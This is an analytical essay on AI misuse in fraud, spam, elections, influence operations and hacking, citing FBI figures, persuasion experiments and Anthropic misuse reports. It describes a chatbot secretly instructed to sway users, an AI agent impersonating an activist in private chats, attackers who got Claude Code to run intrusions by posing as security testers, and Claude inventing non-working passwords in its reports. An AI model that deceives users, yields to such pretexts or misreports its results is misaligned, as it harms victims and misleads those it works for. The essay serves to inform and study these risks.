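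This was a targeted attack. The criminals had to find an employee who could make large payments, learn whose orders that person would follow, and collect enough footage to imitate those people. They also needed accounts to receive the money. AI mattered because it let them fake a call with familiar faces, which the employee trusted after doubting a written message.

Impostors were tricking companies into paying them long before deepfakes existed. The FBI calls this business email compromise, and it cost Americans $3 billion in 2025, according to a brochure from its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI's figures for AI-related losses show that most victims did not mention AI.

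### What the official figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) is the main American record of online crime. The trade publication PPC Land gives its totals for 2025 as 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, with losses up 26% from the year before. The FBI also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time, recording 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) and $893 million in losses (4.3%). Investment scams made up $632 million of those losses. Even if business email compromise accounted for the remaining $261 million, AI-related cases would make up less than 9% of that category's losses.

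The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only when the complaint mentions AI, so the label depends on the victim's account. A widow who spent two months writing to a language model may believe that she was writing to a man. Other victims may blame AI for a voice that was just a good impression, or might mention it because a fake fund promised profits from "AI trading", even if the scammers never used it. Complaints that miss the use of AI are probably much more common than those that wrongly report it, since all 34 insiders used ChatGPT in their work and their victims had no way of knowing.

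The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and over $12 billion in 2024. Victims can report to more than one agency, so adding different agencies' totals together could count some reports twice.

Most victims report to neither. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026) says law enforcement agencies believe that only 2% to 6.7% of victims report their losses, and cites an FTC estimate that Americans actually lost $196 billion in a year. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts 2025 losses at $148.2 billion in total and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, both about seven times the FBI's figures. The AI estimate therefore seems to rest on the assumption that victims of AI-enabled fraud are as likely to report as other victims,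 and it can't correct for those who never realised that AI was involved.

The FBI and FTC published their 2025 figures in the spring of 2026, so full-year figures for 2026 are not out yet. A Consumer Reports survey gives some idea of the current situation. CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* reports that nine in ten Americans said cyberattacks or scams had targeted them, and 17% of consumers said they had lost money to a digital security breach.

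### Growth that began earlier

Reported fraud was rising quickly before generative AI became widely available. An FTC official told Congress that reported losses had grown by nearly 430% since 2020, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, which implies a 2020 total of about $3 billion. The FTC's total for 2022, a year that ended a month after ChatGPT's release, was about $8.8 billion. Losses nearly tripled in the two years before most criminals could have used a chatbot, then rose by about 80% in the next three. They grew by an average of $2.9 billion a year in the earlier period and $2.4 billion a year in the later one, though 2025 alone added $3.4 billion.

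So a little under half of the increase since 2020 came before these tools, and other factors helped drive the rest. The most important is probably cryptocurrency, which makes the money much easier to move. Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment without the recipient's help, so scammers who take it need money mules less. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 72% of investment frauds in the FBI's data involved cryptocurrency, with losses of $7.2 billion.

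Reported losses from crimes involving cryptocurrency rose 22% in a year to $11.4 billion, according to the Consumer Federation of America. That increase of about $2.1 billion is nearly half of the $4.3 billion rise in the FBI's total. AI-related complaints could account for at most a fifth of that $4.3 billion, even if all of those losses were new. The shares overlap because many scams use both cryptocurrency and AI, and AI's true share could be larger if some of its use went undetected.

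Fraud victims can also become targets for more fraud. Herley suggested in 2012 that people who had fallen for a Nigerian scam might also fall for an offer to recover their money. According to ASIS International, the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about such recovery scams in 2025. Criminals impersonated lawyers, officials and, in one scheme, staff of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

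No one has measured how much more the syndicates earn by using chatbots. Better translation must let them reach some people they couldn't before, but they were already making fortunes from scripts and forced labour.

### Spam made for money

Spammers who sell advertising don't have to persuade anybody to pay. A content farm is a website that publishes large amounts of cheap material to attract visitors from search engines. An advertising network automatically pays the owner for the advertisements on the site, so the main costs are writing the pages and getting people to see them.

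Content farms existed before generative AI. Around 2009 an American company, Demand Media, paid freelancers about $15 per article and published thousands of pieces a day. Suppose an article on some obscure question earns $2 in its lifetime. Nobody would commission it for $15, but if generating it costs one cent, it is worth publishing, and so are a million similar articles.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found 49 sites in May 2023 that seemed to consist mostly of AI-written articles. Two years later it had found more than 1,200. One of the early sites published about 1,200 articles a day. NewsGuard also found ads for 141 well-known brands on such sites, and Google's advertising service had placed more than 90% of those ads. The brands probably didn't know where their ads were running, because software chooses where most online ads appear.

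Some people sell AI-generated text directly. In August 2023 the American writer Jane Friedman found books on Amazon under her name that she hadn't written and suspected were AI-generated. Amazon removed them after she complained publicly. The following month it limited authors to three new self-published titles a day, which is more than any human writer would need. Most of these books only waste a buyer's money, but a few could do serious harm. The New York Mycological Society warned people about mushroom-foraging guides that appeared to be AI-written, because a reader who trusts a wrong description may eat something poisonous.

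Spammers also use AI to take visitors from particular competitors. In late 2023, a marketer boasted that he had copied the list of pages on a rival's website, had AI write about 1,800 articles on the same subjects, and captured 3.6 million visits. This fits what Hughes and colleagues found about search manipulation.

This kind of spam depends on search engines, since a page that nobody finds earns nothing. In March 2024 Google banned pages produced in bulk mainly to manipulate its rankings, whether written by people or machines. It later said that this and other changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. Google didn't publish the data behind that figure, and spammers have a strong incentive to keep testing what gets through.

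## Election manipulation

The economic account predicts that cheaper production will do little for people who want to spread political falsehoods, because production was never what limited them. To change an election with a false story, someone has to make it, get it in front of voters, hold their attention, change their beliefs, and then change how they vote or whether they vote. Generative AI mainly makes the first step cheaper.

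The losses along this chain multiply. Suppose a fabricated video appears in the feeds of a million voters. If 10% of them watch enough to take in the claim, 5% of those viewers come to believe it, and 2% of the new believers change their vote, the video changes

1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 100 votes

Cutting the cost of the video from $500 to $1 changes none of these numbers. Making a hundred videos helps only if the extra ones reach new viewers, and voters have no more time to watch than before.

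Election manipulation can be measured by attempts to mislead voters, by reach (the number of real people who see an attempt), and by effect (the change in what those people believe or do). Opinion manipulation was the most common goal in the press reports that Marchal and colleagues coded, but they were counting attempts. View counts are a poor measure of reach because bots can inflate them. Effect is the hardest to observe because nobody can rerun an election without the fake.

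### What people did with AI in 2024

WIRED collected 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, sorted them by intent in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI.

The study found no intent to deceive in 39 of its 78 cases of AI use in elections. Candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they seemed to be trying to improve their campaign material rather than mislead voters. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages, and a clone of his voice read them out. Journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to protect themselves from government punishment. The study also counted wrong answers from chatbots as non-deceptive.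 Four of the remaining 39 cases were financial scams that used a politician's face, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive people about politics.

Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that a photo editor, video editor or voice actor would have charged no more than a few hundred dollars for any of the 39 deceptive items. Their best-known example is a robocall that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the Democratic primary. The call played a fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it about as easily. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. According to the Ash Center's *The apocalypse that wasn’t*, the call didn't appear to make much difference to the vote.

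Cheapfakes, made with ordinary editing, were far more common than AI fakes. In the American election, the News Literacy Project found them seven times as often as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented. In Bangladesh, they were more than 20 times as common. One Indian video cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for his rival, Narendra Modi.

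The cost estimate is good evidence about a single fake, but it doesn't show what happens when thousands of people can make one. A few hundred dollars is a lot more to a bored partisan than to a national campaign, and removing a cost like that is what brought so many people into making fake nudes. Amateurs may well have made many political fakes that WIRED's reporters never saw.

Kapoor and Narayanan explain the lack of visible damage by the demand for political falsehoods. People seek out claims that fit what they already think, and they don't demand high quality. A crude edit is enough for someone who already dislikes the candidate, and even a polished fake will probably fail with someone who supports her. There was little unmet demand, since partisans already had more agreeable falsehoods than they could read. Additional falsehoods compete for the same readers, most of whom need no persuading.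 Kapoor and Narayanan think their argument applies best to polarised countries with close races, where the main parties are about equally able to reach voters. It may hold less well where one side controls most of the media.

Simon and Altay argue more broadly in *Don't Panic Yet* that mass persuasion is hard with any tool. American campaigns, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 election cycle. Yet when the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They also ran nine experiments of their own, and the average effect was again zero. Another research team removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, political knowledge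 or how much people liked the candidates.

The link between people's beliefs and their votes is weak too. Fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs, but Simon and Altay cite several studies in which the corrections barely altered people's feelings about a candidate or their voting intentions. A new falsehood about a candidate may therefore have little effect on votes either. Simon and Altay also point to an oversaturated media landscape, the modest results of AI-driven targeting, and the loyalties and social circumstances that shape a vote long before the campaign begins.

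Most of this evidence comes from American general elections, in which voters know the parties well. It is weaker evidence about a primary, a referendum on an unfamiliar question or a county race where few people have heard of either candidate. Simon and Altay limit the argument to broadly democratic countries.

### The objection that nobody has the data

In the Brookings Institution commentary *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) agree that the worst predictions failed. But they argue that researchers have seen too little of what happened to conclude that AI didn't matter.

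Their main evidence is their own experience. With the American Association of Political Consultants, they tried to build an archive of AI in political communication, including local races, where researchers had suspected AI might matter more. Few consultants submitted examples, perhaps because voters dislike AI in campaigns, so research assistants searched Meta's and Google's advertising archives by hand for a small grey line reading "digitally created". They couldn't search for the label automatically because the platforms left it out of the data that researchers can download. The archive ended up with 71 examples. Three other databases each had fewer than 100, while a team at Purdue University that included posts by ordinary users found almost 500, going back to 2017.

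These numbers weaken any claim about how many attempts there were. The argument about effect is stronger, since the field experiments on campaigning don't depend on counts of deepfakes. But those experiments measure averages over many voters, so they can't rule out that one fake mattered in one place. Lawfare lists some possible cases, including a video in which Moldova's pro-Western president seemed to back a party friendly to Russia, and audio clips in which the leader of a liberal party in Slovakia seemed to discuss vote rigging and raising the price of beer. It treats them as signs of what more sophisticated use could do. Nobody has shown that either changed a result, though there is no good way to show that they didn't.

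Lawfare also cites a fake video showing an opposition lawmaker in a bikini in Bangladesh, a conservative country with a Muslim majority. Even if she lost no votes, the video harmed her in the way that other sexual images made without consent harm the women in them.

### Machines that argue better than people

There is now little doubt that AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a language model about something non-political. The effect is how many points further the first group moved than the control group.

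| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and stood to win £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 individual people in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

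Speed and volume explain most of the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced the AI to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it was only as persuasive as the debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted how much people's views changed better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had told them falsehoods. Someone who wants to mislead voters would therefore lose little persuasive power by having the AI invent its facts.

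AI was also better than the canvassers at getting people to act. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

The effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, no effect was detectable after four and a half months.

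### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

All of these participants had agreed to sit through the conversation, and the researchers had paid them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and its owner secretly wants to change their minds. (Kalla is one of the two political scientists who had combined the 40 field experiments.)

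Researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One kept the normal chatbot. A "stealth" group got a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The last group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. The researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week.

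The researchers chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance of working, since few Americans have firm views on it and it connects naturally to jobs, money and the effects of AI. They also asked about a payment of $1,500 a month, and treated support for it as a vote in an imaginary referendum. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved that vote by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

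The 1-point shift could be due entirely to chance, because the range of plausible values runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was small but probably real, at 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary). The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations on the same scale.

Part of the gap arose because many people in the stealth group never saw the message about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention of it. The researchers then added an economic story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page, but by the end 40% of the group had still not seen the message. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

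Covert persuasion shifted the views of people who encountered it only slightly, by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive exchanges but were no more persuaded. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, inside an answer about something else, while the open chat included 212 words on basic income.

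The comparison partly favors the open conversation, because participants answered the questions straight after it, while a covert mention could have come weeks before the survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, Velez and colleagues found a larger covert effect of about 0.1, still under a third of the open one. They warn against reading that as cause and effect, because people who happened to raise the subject late may differ from the rest.

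Members of the stealth group were also slightly more likely to call the service biased or say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An owner who pushed harder would presumably persuade more people but lose more customers. The risk of losing customers is a weaker restraint on an owner that doesn't need to make money, such as a government that runs the only chatbot its citizens can use.

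### Why strong persuasion can leave little trace

These results are compatible with each other and with the quiet elections of 2024. An experiment fills in most of the chain by design.

| Step | In a persuasion experiment | In ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching people | Researchers recruit and pay them | Four in ten never met the message in eight weeks |
| Holding attention | About 14 minutes on one topic | A sentence or two in an answer about something else |
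| Changing a belief | Large shift, measured at once | Small shift among those who see it, and time for it to fade |
| Changing a vote | A rating or an imaginary ballot | A real choice between parties that voters already know |

If 1% of voters had a long, one-sided conversation with an AI system in the last week of a campaign, and each conversation shifted the voter by 21 points, as the open one on basic income did, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.21 points, or 21,000 votes in an electorate of ten million. If the conversations took place the previous winter and the effect faded to about 14% of its original size, as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the shift would be about 0.03 points, or about 3,000 votes.

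Both figures are probably too high. Opinions about basic income are easier to change than party loyalties, and opponents can use the same tools. The 1% is also a guess. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, which found that about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote.

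A shift of 0.2 points would still decide a very close race. Opinion polls routinely miss by several points, so an effect of this size could exist in every election without appearing in any record. The lack of a recorded effect rules out the landslides that some people feared in 2023, but not small shifts.

The calculation also shows that the danger would come less from better arguments than from a way to get many people into long political conversations shortly before a vote. Campaigns already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and some reportedly use AI to converse with the people who reply. Most recipients have no reason to reply, so distribution remains a problem, but the few who reply might matter a lot to a campaign that can argue with all of them at once.

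### The midterm elections of 2026

The American elections of 3 November 2026 saw far more use of AI than those of 2024. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in unflattering stories about American elections, but Franz and Ridout (2026) reported the same trend on 6 October in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Their somewhat earlier spending figure was already more than a thousand times the 2024 total.

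The enormous growth in uses of AI is weaker evidence against the prediction of little growth than it appears, because many of the advertisements probably replaced ones that the same campaigns would otherwise have filmed. The $137 million spent on 220 advertisements comes to more than $600,000 each. An AI-made video costs almost nothing to produce, so nearly all the money presumably went on showing the ads to people, which campaigns have always paid for.

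Not all use of generative AI in elections was misuse. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton under the slogan "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater." Few viewers probably mistook it for news footage. Another used a fabricated scene to attribute an opinion to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, showing him laughing at cards that read "Death to America". In Texas, a conservative nonprofit ran AI-generated ads that distorted the words and positions of the Senate candidate James Talarico, according to *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026). Ads like these came from the consultants and advocacy groups that make attack ads in every American election, not from foreign agents or amateurs, and AI made the ads cheaper to produce.

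Much of this was legal. Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) notes that no federal law regulates AI in political advertising. By June, at least 29 states had passed laws that restrict or ban it, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that 16 states had passed laws on AI in elections by the end of the 2024 campaign.

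Foreign operators were also active. In October OpenAI said it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 invented news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that some legitimate outlets published them. This let the operation reach those outlets' existing readers instead of having to build its own audience. It is unknown how many people read or believed the stories.

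Experts in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) saw no sign after the vote that AI ads or foreign meddling had changed the outcome. *After the Vote*, by Open Measures, a company that monitors harmful content online, reports that the results raised tensions in political communities but did not lead to disruptive activity. Neither source measured votes. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) describe a meeting of researchers just before the election and conclude that basic questions about how well the technology works remain open.

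CNA's experts thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust. In a March Marist poll, 85% of Americans said AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports a related worry, that voters will start to doubt genuine footage. Politicians caught on a real recording can then dismiss it as fake, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. This harm doesn't require anyone to believe a deepfake, so the evidence of weak persuasion doesn't count against it. But the evidence for it is mostly expert opinion, and trust in politics and the press was falling long before image generators existed.

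Chatbots could also become a channel for election manipulation. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race, and about twice as many had already received election information in an AI search summary, although only 1% called AI their most credible source. Political groups on the left and right now study how chatbots describe their candidates and which sources the chatbots rely on, hoping to change the answers. Influencing these answers is more promising for propagandists than slipping remarks into unrelated conversations, because they normally have to buy voters' attention, and a voter who asks about a candidate is already interested. When the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August, the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy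 theories, but most failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even items they had made themselves.

### Influence operations

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert, effort to change what a population believes or does. Anthropic describes nine in its September 2026 report, all of which used Claude, and rates most of them on the six-category Breakout Scale. In the lowest category, content stays within one community on one platform, and in higher ones it has spread to more platforms and a wider public.

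| Who ran it | What they used Claude for | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A Kenyan marketer | Batches of 50 pro-government posts that imitated ordinary citizens | 1 |
| A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| A Turkish technology firm | Tools to run about 1,000 fake accounts and target voters in Malaysia | 2 |
| People working for an exiled Iranian opposition movement | Impersonating an activist and inventing spokespeople | 2 |
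| One person in rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories for a party out of power | 3 |
| Three Iranian state bodies | Campaign plans, manuals and personas | 3 |
| An operator whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates | A network of about 300 fake influencers, and testimony for a UN meeting | 3 |
| A Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Scripts and posts for a local radio station | 4 |
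| People supplying Russian state media | Articles, captions and voiceover scripts | Not rated |

Output had little to do with reach. The French agency's 8,913 articles would have cost about $134,000 at the $15 per article that Demand Media once paid its freelancers, so AI saved it a good deal of money. But Anthropic found little sign that real people read them. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic had the widest reach because he had a radio station, which broadcast his material every day and passed some of it on to the national broadcaster. The station dates from 2017, when the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, funded it.

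The low ratings partly reflect how Anthropic finds these operations. It sees them while people are still writing the material, and it shut several down before they had an audience. Some would probably have grown if left alone. Anthropic also can't see what happens to the content after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public sources and other companies to find out.

Figures from the operators are even less reliable. The Turkish firm's software showed millions of views for one senior Malaysian official, but its customers could set how many artificial views an account should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister. Clients may therefore be paying for an audience that doesn't exist.

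Only some of the nine were aimed at elections. Before Moldova's parliamentary vote of 28 September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce Russian-language news articles, and amplified fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu. Friendly outlets repeated the stories so that they seemed to have several independent sources. The one post that Anthropic could match exactly had about 2,000 views on Telegram, though other outlets carried versions of the story. The Kenyan marketer's posts were aimed at the 2027 general election and claimed that the opposition was falling apart. Anthropic found that they reached no real people.

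These are largely the adversaries that people worried about in 2023, and their operations did what the warnings described. State institutions, state media and commercial firms ran most of them. With AI, they could produce the output of a much larger staff. In the Bangladeshi case, one person with a script and 29 Claude accounts could supply a stream of invented news for livestreams aimed at villagers with limited literacy. Apart from those backed by a broadcaster, the operations lacked an audience.

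Some of the most serious harm in these cases does not require a mass audience. The group working for the Iranian opposition had an AI agent study about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, then used it to hold political conversations with his contacts inside Iran, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know they were talking to an AI. The group also kept profiles of Iranians that included their arrest histories. In the Central African Republic, the Russian operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

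## Hacking by criminals and states

Unlike propagandists, hackers don't need an audience, only a way in. The economic account therefore predicts that hacking, in contrast to election manipulation, will grow little while break-ins take skill, and possibly a lot once a tool supplies that skill. The evidence conflicts on whether that has happened. Academics who studied forums used by small-time criminals found that AI had changed little by the end of 2025, but Anthropic has documented spies, extortionists and a lone activist who each used AI to attack dozens of organisations.

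### What forum members did with AI

Hughes and colleagues searched their archive of underground posts for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI system). Dropping threads that predated ChatGPT left 97,895 threads, the most recent from December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 other discussions.

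The study also used a language model to label the threads. The model flagged 106 as cases where someone had used AI to overcome a barrier, but its specific labels were almost always wrong. The study's conclusions therefore depend on two readers' judgement rather than on a count.

Most members who made money with AI did so without hacking anything. Some sold e-books written largely by ChatGPT, and others filled websites with articles to earn advertising income or kept up flirtatious chats with paying customers. They often earned a few hundred dollars a week. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing business to AI because their usual victims now went straight to chatbots.

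Beginners who wanted to hack got much less out of AI, because the ready-made scripts they already had were more useful than chatbot-written code they couldn't fix. Experienced members pointed out that users need to know enough to notice when the code is wrong, and mocked those who didn't.

Newcomers also learn through other members, whose company a chatbot can't replace, and forum users complained when others posted machine-written answers.

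The safeguards AI companies built into their models also had some effect. In 2023 and 2024, sellers advertised unrestricted chatbots, and many members asked for free access, but few reported doing anything useful with them. People who said they had developed one much-publicised product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". After late 2024, tricks for getting round mainstream models' safeguards became hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some members turned to open-weight models, on which a trick keeps working, but these models were slower and much less capable.

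The rush for free access suggests latent demand for a machine that would hack on request, but up to the end of 2025 the people on these forums mostly didn't get one.

Hughes and colleagues also found no credible accounts of anyone using a model to find a new flaw in software, and nobody seemed to be selling AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) to run criminal services. They argue that if these things worked, somebody would be selling them or boasting about them. That is reasonable for forums where people sell almost everything else, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the trade may have moved to Telegram and Discord.

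In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, researchers tell industry "don't panic yet". They see a more immediate danger in companies and members of the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals can attack with little skill.

### A year of banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, reached a more worrying conclusion from a different population, 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify what the user was doing.

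Each account got a score from 0 to 100, the sum of points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or potential damage. An account can therefore score fairly high without having a victim. For example, a user who built working malware but, as far as Anthropic knows, never used it still gets points for the first two parts. The score measures how concerning the misuse was and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

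The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more users, including some with low or moderate skill, asking for help with live operations inside networks they had already entered. They say better detection may explain part of the rise.

The share of riskier accounts can also rise because low-risk users leave. Suppose investigators classify 100 low-risk accounts and 50 riskier ones in the first half of the year, so a third are riskier. If 60 of the low-risk users give up or move to another company's model, and nothing else changes, the share becomes 50 out of 90, or 56%. The change in requests suggests that these departures aren't the whole explanation, but the percentages alone aren't enough to rule that out.

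Guru and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.28) between the points for technical skill and the rest of the score. Differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the remaining points. The number of different techniques a user tried was an equally weak predictor.

This fits the idea that AI lets unskilled people do dangerous things, but the way investigators choose accounts to study could produce some of the same pattern. They might look into a known expert who has asked for little, but notice a novice only when the novice does something alarming. Novices would then look about as dangerous as experts among the accounts studied, even if most novices on the service achieve nothing.

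Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 users, 69% had the model help develop tools, mainly malware. Hughes and colleagues also saw some benefit from AI in programming, for people who could already code. Only 54 users (6.5%) used the model to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. The two studies differ mainly over the smaller group who use AI during the attack itself.

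### The espionage campaign of 2025

One of the banned users received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes this user's operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

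The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Anthropic estimates carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical steps without help, at a rate no human team could match. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours trying to get into a system, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. People chose the targets, decided when to move from scouting systems to attacking them, and approved what to steal. They got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences.

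The AI also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

The 80% to 90% figure measures AI's share of the work, not its share of the expertise. People built the system that divided the attack into small tasks, and Anthropic calls the group well resourced and professionally coordinated. It was a sophisticated adversary doing what people had feared such groups would do. But it relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, so others could copy the approach.

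Hughes and colleagues cite a critic who inferred a high failure rate and doubted that the efficiency gains mattered much. If "a handful" means five, the attackers breached about one target in six. That isn't necessarily a poor result for a spy, because a failed attack wastes little effort when each stage needs only a few minutes of a person's time.

### Cases from 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was describing a much wider range of attackers. Its report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 includes these hacking cases:

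| Who | Targets | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, whose activity matches a known Russian state group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Mail records from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African government body |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts | Many companies, with about 200 more reached through one supplier | Over a terabyte of data from one technology provider, and access to tens of millions of airline passenger records |
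| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | A series of companies, then about 30 AI companies in four days | 26 gigabytes from one victim, for which he sought $1.5 to $2.5 million |
| A French-speaking activist working alone | 42 organisations connected with European politics | Access to at least 14 of them, and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

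Some of the attacks took only hours. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let their holder into an account without a password, from over 40 organisations in 34 hours.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* draws the same conclusion from the cases. The conclusion is both that an attack now needs fewer people and that those people need less skill.

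One activist attacked 42 organisations and built a search engine where visitors could look up, by name, people linked to a political movement. The site held tens of millions of rows of data, some of it from health and justice records that other people had stolen. A project like this used to need several programmers.

The evidence for the second claim is thinner. The two Chinese undergraduates were studying computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. The ShinyHunters name was attached to huge thefts before these cases. Anthropic says AI turned the activist from a low-level political hacker into an advanced threat, but it says little about what he could do before. Its observation that the criminals often didn't understand the systems they had entered is better evidence. They gave the AI a general goal, such as finding customer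 data, and let it work out the details, which takes less knowledge than finding the data themselves.

All of the cases began with familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody had updated, and none depended on an entirely new kind of attack. People still chose the victims and handled the money, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step. Giving the AI more independence therefore lowers the cost of an attack but does not necessarily make it worse for the victim.

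Anthropic had no comparison group when it judged how much AI helped the attackers. The company believes campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, and its investigators are in a good position to judge. But ShinyHunters had stolen data from large numbers of people before, and nobody knows how much its affiliates would have stolen in 2026 without AI. The thefts did serious harm, but it would be wrong to attribute all of it to AI.

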